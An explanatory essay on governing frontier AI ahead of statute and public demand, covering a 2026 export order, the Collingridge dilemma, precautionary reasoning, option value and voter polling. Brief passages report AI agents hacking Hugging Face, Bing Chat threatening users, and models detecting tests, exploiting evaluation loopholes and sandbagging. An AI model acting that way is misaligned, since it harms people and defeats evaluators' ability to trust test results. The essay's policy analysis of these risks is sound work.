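# Governing AI before the law or public demand is in place

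## What it means to govern AI ahead of law and public demand

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent a letter ordering Anthropic, maker of the Claude AI models, to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from all customers worldwide. No US statute requires a licence to release an AI model. Rozenshtein (2026) explained in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department most likely relied on a 2018 export law.

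A government acts early when it moves before anyone has proven the harm, before a legislature has specifically authorised the measure by statute, or before the public demands it. A measure can be early in one of these senses and late in another, and which complaint against it is fair depends on the sense in which it is early.

### Ahead of proof, of statute and of the public

California, New York and Illinois all have safety laws for frontier models, meaning AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, lists these laws among those that a pending federal bill would replace. The laws mainly address catastrophes that have not happened, so the three legislatures acted before there was proof of the danger, but they did so by passing statutes. The European Union similarly took up a ban on social scoring, in which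 a state uses AI to watch its citizens and rate their behaviour, when no government could monitor and score all its citizens in real time, according to *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025). Critics of such laws can argue that legislators misjudged the danger, but can hardly deny that they had the authority to make that judgment.

The White House accord of September 2026 came before the law but not before public concern. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it, and it relies largely on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess the safety of AI models. No statute backs it, so a company that withdraws breaks no law. By the time it was signed, AI agents from OpenAI had hacked another company, Hugging Face, as WLRN recounted in *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Most Americans already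 thought that AI was developing too fast.

Whether the accord also came before there was proof of harm depends on the harm. The Hugging Face break-in is good evidence that AI agents can attack computer systems on their own, but much weaker evidence that AI will one day escape human control altogether, the danger that worries many of the people now asking for rules.

A measure can also have evidence and legal authority but no public demand. An executive order of 2 June 2026 directed the Treasury to create a clearinghouse that coordinates scans for software flaws and distributes the repairs, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Flawed software is an old and well-documented problem, and companies choose whether to take part in the clearinghouse. Few voters would think to ask for one. Much technical regulation also lacks public demand, and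 this tends to become a weakness later, when a new government cuts the budget and hardly anyone outside the field notices.

The June letter came before Congress had set up any licensing scheme for AI models, and while the two sides disputed the evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the flaws at issue as minor and within the reach of other public models. The company did not object to government having the power to block a release, but it wanted that power to sit inside a "statutory process" with clear and fair rules.

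### The Collingridge dilemma

The standard account of the drawbacks of waiting for proof comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harmful effects, people must know that it has or will have them, and they must still be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

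Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the motor car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution, the lead in petrol or the changes in social life. Decades later these effects were obvious, but it was hard to do much about the car. He called the first problem the prediction horn of the dilemma and the second the control horn.

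Collingridge never set out his dilemma as a formal argument, so Croy (1996) did so in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In Croy's version, anyone who wants to control a technology must either predict its consequences early or react to them as they unfold. Both approaches fail, because predictions are unreliable and the technology has become rigid by the time its consequences appear.

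The rigidity is partly technical, because mature technologies depend on one another and changing one means changing many others. It is also political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, points out that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while the harms are delayed and fall on everybody. By the time the harm is plain, there are usually people who gain from the technology and have good reason to defend it.

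Collingridge thought there was still hope of controlling technology. Genus and Stirling complain that writers on responsible innovation constantly cite his dilemma but engage much less with the rest of his argument. Collingridge had little faith in better forecasting because he thought people dealing with a new technology decide in ignorance, without knowing the range of things that might happen. He advised them to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where they can discover a mistake quickly and undo the damage, both at little expense. He also wanted them to keep several technical options open so that society never depends on one. *The Science Fiction Science Method* offers flexible rules and early prediction of possible futures as two ways out of the dilemma. Collingridge would have accepted the flexible rules but doubted the predictions.

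Officials who followed this advice would prefer measures they can drop as fast as they adopt them. The June letter meets that standard fairly well, since the Commerce Department lifted its controls eighteen days later, whereas a badly drafted statute might have lasted for years.

Croy objects that corrigibility costs money and somebody has to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it either. Future mistakes may also turn out to be trivial or rare, in which case the money spent on flexibility would be wasted. So the remedy requires some of the foresight that Collingridge had ruled out. Croy answers that prediction comes in degrees, since someone judging the electric car in 1990 knew far more about its likely effects than anyone knew about the effects of cars in 1908. This seems right, and it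 makes the dilemma less severe, though it doesn't resolve it.

In 1980, Collingridge saw civil nuclear power as the clearest example of his dilemma, but *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts it among the successes of risk management. Only one commercial reactor in the United States has failed on a large scale, at Three Mile Island in 1979, and the radiation is projected to cause no deaths. The article finds that industrial countries have done well where a technology was new but caused harm in a familiar way, and where engineers and regulators could build precautions into equipment and routines. They have done worse with newly identified causes of harm, with risks that depend on how people respond to an invention, and with capabilities that are diffuse and hard to define. General-purpose AI closely fits that last description. Its use to break into computers is a more familiar kind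 of harm, which may be one reason so much early action on AI has begun with cybersecurity.

Scientists who advise governments on AI describe a version of this problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials may adopt useless or harmful policies if they act on thin evidence, but may leave society exposed if they wait. Collingridge emphasized that delay would make control expensive, whereas the evidence dilemma also includes the harm that people might suffer in the meantime. Legal scholars also describe a "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) defines as the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. This is separate from Collingridge's dilemma, because a legislature that could pass a law overnight would still not know what to put in it.

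### Who may order what

An official can compel a company to do something only if the law gives the official the power to do so. In the United States, a statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. Congress seldom settles every detail. Instead, it delegates by giving an agency a power, with a purpose and some limits, and leaving the agency to fill in the rest. The power that a statute gives an official or agency is called statutory authority.

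The June letter illustrates the chain. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, under which the Commerce Department controls exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civil and military uses. One of the department's bureaus administers the detailed regulations. Rozenshtein thinks the letter rested on this authority, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) gives the same explanation. This was uncertain because the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis.

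An agency that wants to bind a whole industry normally has to go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which it publishes a draft, lets anyone comment, and considers the comments before issuing a final rule. This can take a year or more, but it lets companies and the public point out errors, and it leaves a record that a court can check. Under export law, the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company at once by sending it an "is informed" letter. This doesn't require a public rule, so outsiders lose the chance to see the department's reasons.

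An executive order is a president's written instruction to the executive branch. It can direct agencies only in using powers they already have, and it needs a separate legal basis to bind private parties. A later president can revoke it with a signature. For example, the order of 29 September 2026, which the White House announced in a *Fact Sheet* (2026), replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". US government documents have used the new term since then because of the order, but companies and newspapers don't have to.

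The December 2025 executive order against state AI laws was a more serious test of what such orders can do. The administration wanted a single national framework instead of differing state rules. Congress can create one by statute, because valid federal law overrides conflicting state law (preemption), but a president cannot do so alone. The order therefore directed federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state laws and to consider withholding certain grants, as Lau, Tolentino and colleagues (2026) describe in *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, responded that "an executive order can't block states", and states continued to legislate. By May 2026, the Justice Department had set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, but the Commerce Department's review of those laws and related work at two other agencies had stalled,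 according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

Judicial review usually comes only after an agency has acted. A person or company injured by the action can generally ask a federal court to decide whether the agency had the power it claimed and followed the proper procedure, and the court can strike the action down. Legion LegalTech, a legal technology firm, filed a federal lawsuit over the June controls, as Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) report in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The Commerce Department withdrew the controls at the end of the month but said it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Courts work slowly, so a measure that lasts less than three weeks can have its full effect before a judge rules on it.

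### Support and salience

Public demand for a policy depends on salience as well as support. Support is the share of people who tell pollsters they favour the policy. Salience is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, for instance when they vote. Someone may favour strict rules for AI but never think of them when voting, so a measure can have wide support before there is any real demand for it.

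Support for a particular AI rule and the importance voters give the issue have to be measured with different poll questions. In a September 2026 poll cited by the Associated Press in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast". That is an opinion about the technology, and it measures neither support for a rule nor the issue's importance. In an exit poll at the congressional elections in November, which came closer to measuring importance, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their choice, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

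Even that figure needs some caution. Voters could name several major factors, so it does not rank AI against prices or health care. It also combines AI with data centres, which people may oppose because of electricity bills or the use of local land. On the same day, voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. The exit poll does not show how many voters had the safety of frontier models in mind, but it does make it hard to argue, after November 2026, that voters ignore AI as a whole. A claim that officials are "ahead of the public" therefore needs a date and a measure of public opinion.

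### The position in December 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States has no comprehensive federal statute on frontier models. One of several pending bills, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend the development or use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk"; its Democratic co-author is reworking it and may go ahead without her Republican partner, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January, but the Associated Press finds no clear consensus on what a final law should contain or whether it should override state standards, and Trump resists anything that might hinder the industry. For now, the government relies on voluntary arrangements and improvised uses of older laws, of which the June export letter is the plainest example.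 The executive order of 2 June invites but does not require developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before a wider release. The companies that signed the September accord met officials on 3 December and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026). They also said they "will aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

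## The reasons given for acting before the harm is proven

Most arguments for acting on AI before anyone has proven the harm come from older disputes over pollution and the loss of wild land. One is the precautionary principle, a family of rules holding that lack of scientific certainty is not by itself a reason to delay protective measures. Another, from economics, concerns the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. AI researchers have since adapted both.

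### The precautionary principle

The best-known version is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under Principle 15, governments that face a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of "full scientific certainty" as an excuse to put off cost-effective steps to protect the environment. Applied to a new technology, the argument goes like this:

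1. The technology threatens serious or irreversible damage.
2. A cost-effective measure would prevent some of that damage.
3. Lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone such a measure.
4. Therefore officials should not postpone the measure just because the science is unsettled.

This is the weak form of the principle, and it leaves officials free not to act for other reasons, such as a shortage of money. They must still weigh the evidence, because judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some idea of how likely the damage is. The American legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak form a truism, but a useful one, because interest groups sometimes demand certainty before anyone spends money, as do some voters. He cites a 1998 poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until they were sure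 that it was a problem.

The strong form puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. Sunstein's main example is a 1998 statement by a group of scientists, officials and activists who met at Wingspread, Wisconsin. They dropped Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage, and argued that any activity posing a plausible risk to health or the environment must stop until someone shows that it is safe.

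Sunstein objects that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". Stopping an activity can also harm people, and those who want to stop it can seldom prove that it won't. In *Paralyzing Principle*, a piece for the Cato Institute, he writes that the strong form forbids every course of action, including inaction. For example, releasing an AI model that is good at finding security flaws in software may help criminals break into hospitals, but withholding it may leave hospitals with flaws that their own engineers would have found with its help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it uncertain whether attackers or defenders will gain more from such tools. Neither the developer nor the official who wants to block the release can prove that their choice is safe, so the strong form forbids both choices.

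Sunstein thinks people overlook this problem because of how they perceive risk. They feel losses more keenly than gains of the same size, so they notice the damage a new technology might do and overlook the benefits they would miss without it. They also worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. A defender of the strong form could answer that new activities should bear the burden of proof because the world got along without them. But this assumes that the world without them is reasonably safe, which isn't true for someone with an untreatable disease.

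Many rules lie between the weak and strong forms. Sunstein borrows a list of them from another legal scholar, Richard Stewart. It runs from the rule that uncertainty is no bar to regulation, through safety margins and a duty to use the best available technology, to prohibition. Sunstein adds a rule that people who expose others to a possible danger must disclose what they know about it. He suggests that governments match their response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify telling the public, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. An official who invokes precaution would then have to explain why the evidence supports the chosen measure rather than a milder one.

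### When the harm would be catastrophic

Proponents can also defend the strong form of the precautionary principle by limiting it to the worst harms. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) argued for special precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He gave three grounds in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006). People sometimes underestimate how much a small chance of an enormous loss should count. Politicians put off precautions that have immediate costs but bring benefits only in the distant future. And officials often face uncertainty rather than risk, meaning that they don't know the probabilities.

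Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, describes an intermediate case in which officials know only that the chance of a catastrophe is between 1% and 10%. They can't calculate an exact expected loss, but they know enough not to treat the danger as negligible.

Narrowing the principle removes much of the paralysis, because lost profits or a delayed product no longer count as harms that forbid a precaution. But the paralysis returns if the precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Someone could argue that slowing AI research would delay a defence against the next pandemic, or let a hostile state take the lead. Taking the precaution and not taking it would then both have a catastrophic worst case, and officials would have to compare how likely each is.

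In a 2006 article, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Drawing on John Rawls, he set three conditions for officials to use it: they have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could not accept. He also restricted the rule to realistic threats, so that nobody could justify a policy by imagining a far-fetched disaster.

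AI meets these conditions only in part. Researchers have no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate a probability, so Gardiner's condition about probabilities seems to hold. The condition about gains is much harder to meet, because a patient waiting for a new medicine cares a great deal about what AI might add to medical research. A precaution that gives up little meets it more easily, but may also fail to prevent the catastrophe. Whether the other options are unacceptable depends on how realistic one thinks it is that people could lose control of AI, which is what the two sides disagree about.

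*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two justifications for giving worst cases extra weight, aversion to ambiguity and avoidance of risk. Someone averse to ambiguity assumes unfavourable probabilities when precise ones are unavailable, and should become less cautious as evidence improves. Someone who avoids risk gives bad outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are clear, and could favour strict rules however much researchers learn.

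In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) thinks the maximin rule, which favours the option with the least bad worst case, is generally a terrible idea for regulation because it is likely to leave people worse off. He makes exceptions, including when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. But ordinary cost-benefit analysis may also favour preventing those cases, so officials might not need maximin.

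### Option value and the cost of waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher published an argument about whether to develop or preserve a natural area, and Claude Henry independently reached a similar result. Preserving the area leaves open the choice to develop it later, while development may be impossible to undo. If people will learn more about the area's value, a developer who goes ahead now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. That chance has an option value, which Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, describes as the value of precautions that keep flexibility for an uncertain future.

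The argument needs three premises: one of the available choices is hard to undo, officials will learn something relevant later, and they will still be able to act on it. If all three hold, a choice they can undo has value beyond its immediate results. The argument can support or oppose early action on AI. A developer who publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them, which favours caution before release. A regulation can also be hard to undo, which favours waiting before adopting one.

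An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations trade off. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a danger from AI is real. If it is, the loss is 100 without protection and 20 with a protective measure that costs c. If officials wait, there is a 50% chance that proof arrives in time for them to adopt the measure.

- If officials act now, they pay c whether or not the danger is real, and there is a 10% chance of losing a further 20. The expected cost is c + 2.
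- If they wait, they pay nothing when the danger is unreal. When it is real, half the time they pay c and lose 20, and half the time they lose 100. The expected cost is 0.1 × (0.5 × (c + 20) + 0.5 × 100), which comes to 0.05c + 6.

Acting now is better than waiting when c + 2 is less than 0.05c + 6, which is true when c, the cost of acting, is below about 4.2. If officials had to choose now or never, doing nothing would cost 10 on average, so acting would make sense whenever c was below 8. The chance to wait and learn therefore nearly halves the most that is worth paying to act now.

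Now suppose officials can recover half of c whenever the danger proves unreal, for example by repealing the measure early. The danger proves unreal 90% of the time, so the expected cost of acting falls to 0.55c + 2, and acting is better whenever c is below 8.

| Cost of the measure (c) | Act now, nothing recoverable | Act now, half recoverable | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| 6 | 8.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |
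| 10 | 12.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Officials should act if the measure costs 2 and wait if it costs 10, whether or not they can undo it. If it costs 6, they should act only if they can undo it. Measures that cost little and can be undone are therefore the easiest to justify early.

The result depends on how likely the danger is and when proof arrives. If the probability is 1% instead of 10%, the limit for an irreversible measure falls from 4.2 to about 0.4. Officials who know only that the probability lies between the two could justify a measure that costs 0.3, but could not be sure about one that costs 3. If proof always came in time, waiting would be better than any measure with a positive cost, and if it never did, the limit would return to 8.

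The example also makes repeal look easier than it often is. Officials recover half the cost only if the danger turns out not to be real, and a few years without a catastrophe don't prove that when the catastrophe would be rare anyway. If nobody can prove it, a measure may stay in force long after a sensible official would have dropped it.

### The evidence dilemma

The evidence dilemma applies this kind of reasoning to general-purpose AI. Independent experts writing at the request of governments first described it in the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which warned that early measures might be "ineffective or unnecessary", but that waiting could make it impossible to reduce the danger if capabilities leapt suddenly. The 2026 edition is more pessimistic about early measures and adds that ineffective ones could become entrenched.

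The dilemma matters more because good evidence arrives slowly, and the 2026 edition gives several reasons why. Developers can't always predict what a new model will do, and researchers often can't explain why it produced a particular answer. Companies keep much of what they know about their training data and safety problems to themselves, and have internal systems more capable than those the public can use. Waiting may eventually fill the gaps in the science, but it won't make companies publish what they already know.

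Under the evidence dilemma, acting early and waiting might both go badly, so whether governments should act depends on how badly and how often each does. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper on AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks, accepts that precautions taken on limited evidence are more likely to be counterproductive. But it rejects waiting for conclusive evidence when the harm would be severe, because by then it may be too late to prevent it.

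The paper then sorts risks into those that researchers should start working on now and those they can leave until they know more about the relevant capabilities. This is a sensible way to plan research, where a false alarm wastes some work. It gives less support to a binding law, because a mistaken law burdens people who had no part in the decision.

Evidence sometimes appears before the worst harm, as it did with the break-in at Hugging Face, and people who favour waiting can cite that incident to argue that waiting is tolerable. But waiting works as a general policy only if other dangers also come with early warning, and there is little reason to expect that all of them will.

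### Rules that produce evidence

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a shortage of evidence is a reason to adopt some rules sooner. They were responding to calls for a high standard of proof before regulation. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, had vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Seventeen researchers had argued that only strong evidence of a risk should justify policies that are hard to reverse.

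Casper and colleagues base their reply on the premise that good policy needs evidence about AI's risks. Companies hold much of that evidence and have reasons not to publish it, but rules requiring them to document and report what they know would make it available. The case for such rules is therefore stronger when governments know less.

One example given is Bing Chat, an AI assistant that Microsoft announced in 2023 and that threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers that an opponent could later use in court, so a company that isn't required to record a danger may be safest keeping no record of it.

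A good safety record can also mislead, because ordinary use may provide very little evidence about rare disasters. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues think those successes led engineers to neglect safety warnings.

Much of Casper and colleagues' argument depends on the difference between substantive and process rules. A substantive rule limits what a developer may do with an AI system, while a process rule limits how the developer goes about it. For food, banning an ingredient is a substantive rule and requiring nutrition facts on the label is a process rule. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule. They instead list fifteen goals for process rules, including a register of frontier models, internal and independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection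 for whistleblowers. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise calls for policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers so that researchers can study the risks.

In the worked example above, suppose the protective measure costs 6 and nothing is recoverable, so officials do better to wait. If a reporting rule raised the chance of timely proof from 50% to 80%, the expected cost of waiting would fall from 6.3 to about 4.1. The rule would be worth adopting if it cost up to about 2.2, even though the danger is probably not real.

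Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they call the downside of a registration rule "practically negligible". Paperwork is cheap for a company that already employs a safety team, but an independent assessment can cost a smaller developer a lot. They answer that leading developers have already committed to many of the listed practices, which is true but doesn't help the smaller ones. Some of their goals also go beyond gathering information. They want courts to be able to compare a company's safety documents with its rivals', so that companies feel pressure to behave more safely. A developer could reasonably see this as control over its conduct.

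Opponents also fear that reports will lead to stricter laws. Casper and colleagues reply that, if this happens, it will be because the information persuaded policymakers, as it should in a democracy. This seems right in principle, but one alarming incident report can also persuade legislators to pass a bad law.

The paper is less fair when it compares its opponents to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which spent years demanding more proof. Casper and colleagues point out that five of the seventeen researchers had industry ties that the original article did not disclose. That is a good reason to read the article carefully, but it doesn't make the article's argument wrong. The paper's historical examples are also selective, because tobacco, acid rain, ozone depletion and climate change all turned out to be real dangers. A proper test of early action would include alarms that proved false.

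### Measures triggered by a tested capability

Governments could also decide on their response in advance and impose it only when a test shows that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. AI companies already make "if-then" commitments of this kind. For example, a company may promise to restrict access to a model if tests show that it could help someone build a weapon. The argument is that a test can detect a dangerous capability before anyone uses it to do harm, and that agreeing on safeguards beforehand saves time. If both are true, governments can avoid the burden of strict measures until they need them and still act in time.

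The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* describes two kinds of scheme. The first imposes safeguards when new evidence of danger appears, while the second requires a developer to provide evidence of safety before release. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the developer can then release the model under the first kind of scheme but not the second.

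According to the 2026 edition, several developers' tests in 2025 could not rule out that new models might help novices develop biological weapons, so the developers released the models with additional safeguards. In effect, they applied the strong form's burden of proof to one danger. Because the remedy was safeguards and not a ban, the public still got the models, and Sunstein's paralysis did not arise. A general duty to prove safety would be much harder to meet, since researchers cannot yet give reliable numerical assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

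All of this depends on accurate tests. The 2026 edition reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. In experiments, models have also performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, which researchers call sandbagging. Tests can also err in the other direction, as good results on a standard test often overstate how useful a model is in practice. In the worked example, a bad test would lower the chance that proof comes in time, even though officials believed they had raised it.

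Somebody also has to choose the threshold. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but these cover different risks and define dangerous capabilities differently. The 2026 edition found no established way to check a developer's decision, before release, that the remaining risk was acceptable. A government that writes a company's threshold into law would therefore adopt a judgment that nobody outside the company had tested.

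### The case against acting early

The most direct objection is that early rules deprive people of the benefits of AI. If AI can improve medicine, research and education, a rule that delays those improvements will leave some people worse off. These losses are easy to miss because nobody can identify the patients an earlier treatment would have saved. Sunstein adds that heavy spending on a small risk can itself damage health.

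The risk of delay is a strong argument against a long ban on new models but a weak one against incident reports, which delay very little. Safety rules may speed up the use of AI in some cases by easing companies' worries. The *Singapore Consensus* cites business polling and research suggesting that worries about safety and risk have become a leading obstacle to adoption, though the polling doesn't show that any particular rule would lead companies to use AI sooner.

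Rules can also become outdated. Some existing rules apply only to models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by letting it compute longer when answering a question, and the 2026 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* warns that this may weaken such thresholds. The rule could then miss a capable model while covering a less capable one. Casper and colleagues still defend computation thresholds for process rules, because a mistake there mostly means unnecessary paperwork. They accept that a restriction on deploying models needs more careful analysis and criteria that officials can adapt.

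Other critics want governments to compare AI's dangers with those people already face. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argues that regulators should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. A chatbot that repeats instructions from a public website adds little danger, so marginal risk is the right thing to try to measure. But waiting to act until it has been measured demands the kind of proof that the weak precautionary principle rejects. The comparison can also hide a gradual increase in danger, because each new model can look acceptable if it is only slightly more dangerous than the last.

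The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is meaningless because there are no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a calculation that starts from "10%" gives officials false confidence. That wouldn't justify waiting, because the choice to wait also rests on a guess about the danger. The lack of probabilities is also one of Gardiner's conditions for concentrating on the worst case, so the same premise can support acting early.

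In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They oppose policies that try to prevent misuse by keeping powerful AI in a few hands, partly because these would concentrate power and leave society dependent on a few companies. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. They still support some early action, such as research on risks and better reporting of incidents.

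Resilience has an advantage when nobody knows which danger will appear. Better-defended hospital computers are useful even if AI never becomes much more dangerous, because criminals already attack hospitals. In the worked example, this would recover part of the cost even if the danger turned out not to be real. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* also predicts that safeguards will sometimes fail, and does not recommend relying on any single defence. It describes stronger infrastructure, tools to detect AI-generated content and institutions that can respond to new threats as ways to absorb the harm that safeguards don't prevent.

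The argument for relying mainly on resilience is weaker if the harm might be too large or too fast for society to recover from. Narayanan and Kapoor think this unlikely because they expect slow change, so their policy also depends on a forecast. Resilience also takes time to build, so a government that waits for proof of an AI-assisted attack before it repairs old hospital systems may not finish the repairs before those hospitals are attacked.

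## Why weak public attention holds back early measures

A government that wants to repair old hospital systems before anyone attacks them must find the money while voters are asking for other things. Most Americans in 2026 wanted more regulation of AI, but few voters ranked it among the issues they cared about most. A legislature can go years without acting on a popular idea if nobody will punish it for the delay.

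### Wide support, little weight

The Argument, an American online magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity to extinction, while 6% put AI among their top two issues. 25% of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two.

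By subtraction, only about 2% of voters both expected extinction and ranked AI highly. Roughly one in fourteen of the 27% who expected extinction ranked AI highly, hardly more than the share of all voters who did. Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Many respondents may also have agreed with an alarming statement without firmly believing it, in which case the 27% is too high. A politician who read these figures would expect few votes from either group.

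Support for regulation was much wider. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey that a Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran together. Quinnipiac University paid for its own poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the University of Pennsylvania paid for the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) comes from the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter AI policy.

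| Poll | Sample and dates (2026) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News (Balara) | 1,002 registered voters, 15–18 May | How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? | 40% extremely, 37% very urgent |
| Quinnipiac University | 1,397 adults, 19–23 March | Is the government doing enough to regulate the use of AI? | 74% not enough, 13% enough |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, first wave | 1,330 adults, 17 February–20 March | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 65% too little, 26% about right, 8% too much |
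| Annenberg Public Policy Center, second wave | 1,320 adults, 16 June–19 July | The same | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely voters, 10–11 June | Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation? | 78% standards, 8% no regulation |

Question wording accounts for some of the differences between polls. Quinnipiac and Annenberg polled in nearly the same weeks and got results nine points apart, probably because Annenberg let people answer "about the right amount", and a quarter of them did. The AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between standards that it said would address extreme risks, such as bioweapons and AI evading human control, and an alternative that left all responsibility with users, which few people would choose. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support ranged from 59% to 78%. Support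 was lowest for national-security testing of the most capable models, which is close to what the government now invites developers to accept.

None of these questions made people choose between AI and something else they wanted from government. A voter can tell Fox News that AI rules are extremely urgent and think the same of food prices. Fox did ask about one trade-off, and 80% wanted regulation to put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. But that question was about how to regulate AI, so it doesn't show how many voters would give up action on prices to get AI rules.

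### How a popular bill stalls

Congress has room for only a few large bills a year, because committee hearings, debating time and the attention of party leaders are scarce. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on interviews with people in and around the federal government to conclude that a proposal gets a brief chance when officials recognise a problem, a workable solution is ready and the political mood favours action, all at the same time. In mid-2026 officials knew about the dangers of AI and members of Congress had bills, but voters mostly pressed them on other matters.

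Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explained in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) why policy can stand still for decades and then change abruptly. Small circles of specialists, typically an agency, a congressional committee and the industry they deal with, can together handle hundreds of subjects at once, but Congress as a whole can take up only a few. A policy therefore tends to stay as it is until people outside its specialist circle take up the subject. In civil nuclear power, one of their main examples, supporters ran the policy among themselves for years, until critics took their case to other committees, regulators and the courts.

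AI regulation competes for attention with issues that more voters consider a high priority. National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war* reports on an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten registered voters wanted the next Congress to make lowering the cost of living a high priority, about seven in ten said the same of ending the war with Iran, and about four in ten said it of new laws regulating AI. Four in ten is a lot of people, but a party leader with time for only two of these issues would not pick AI. A measure against a harm that has yet to happen is at a further disadvantage, since nobody can testify at a hearing to having suffered it.

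Voters who want stricter AI rules also can't use their vote to get them if they see no difference between the parties on AI. In the spring, 24% of Americans thought that Kamala Harris, the Democrat who lost the 2024 presidential election, would have done about as well as Trump on AI regulation, the highest such figure among eight policy areas, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026).

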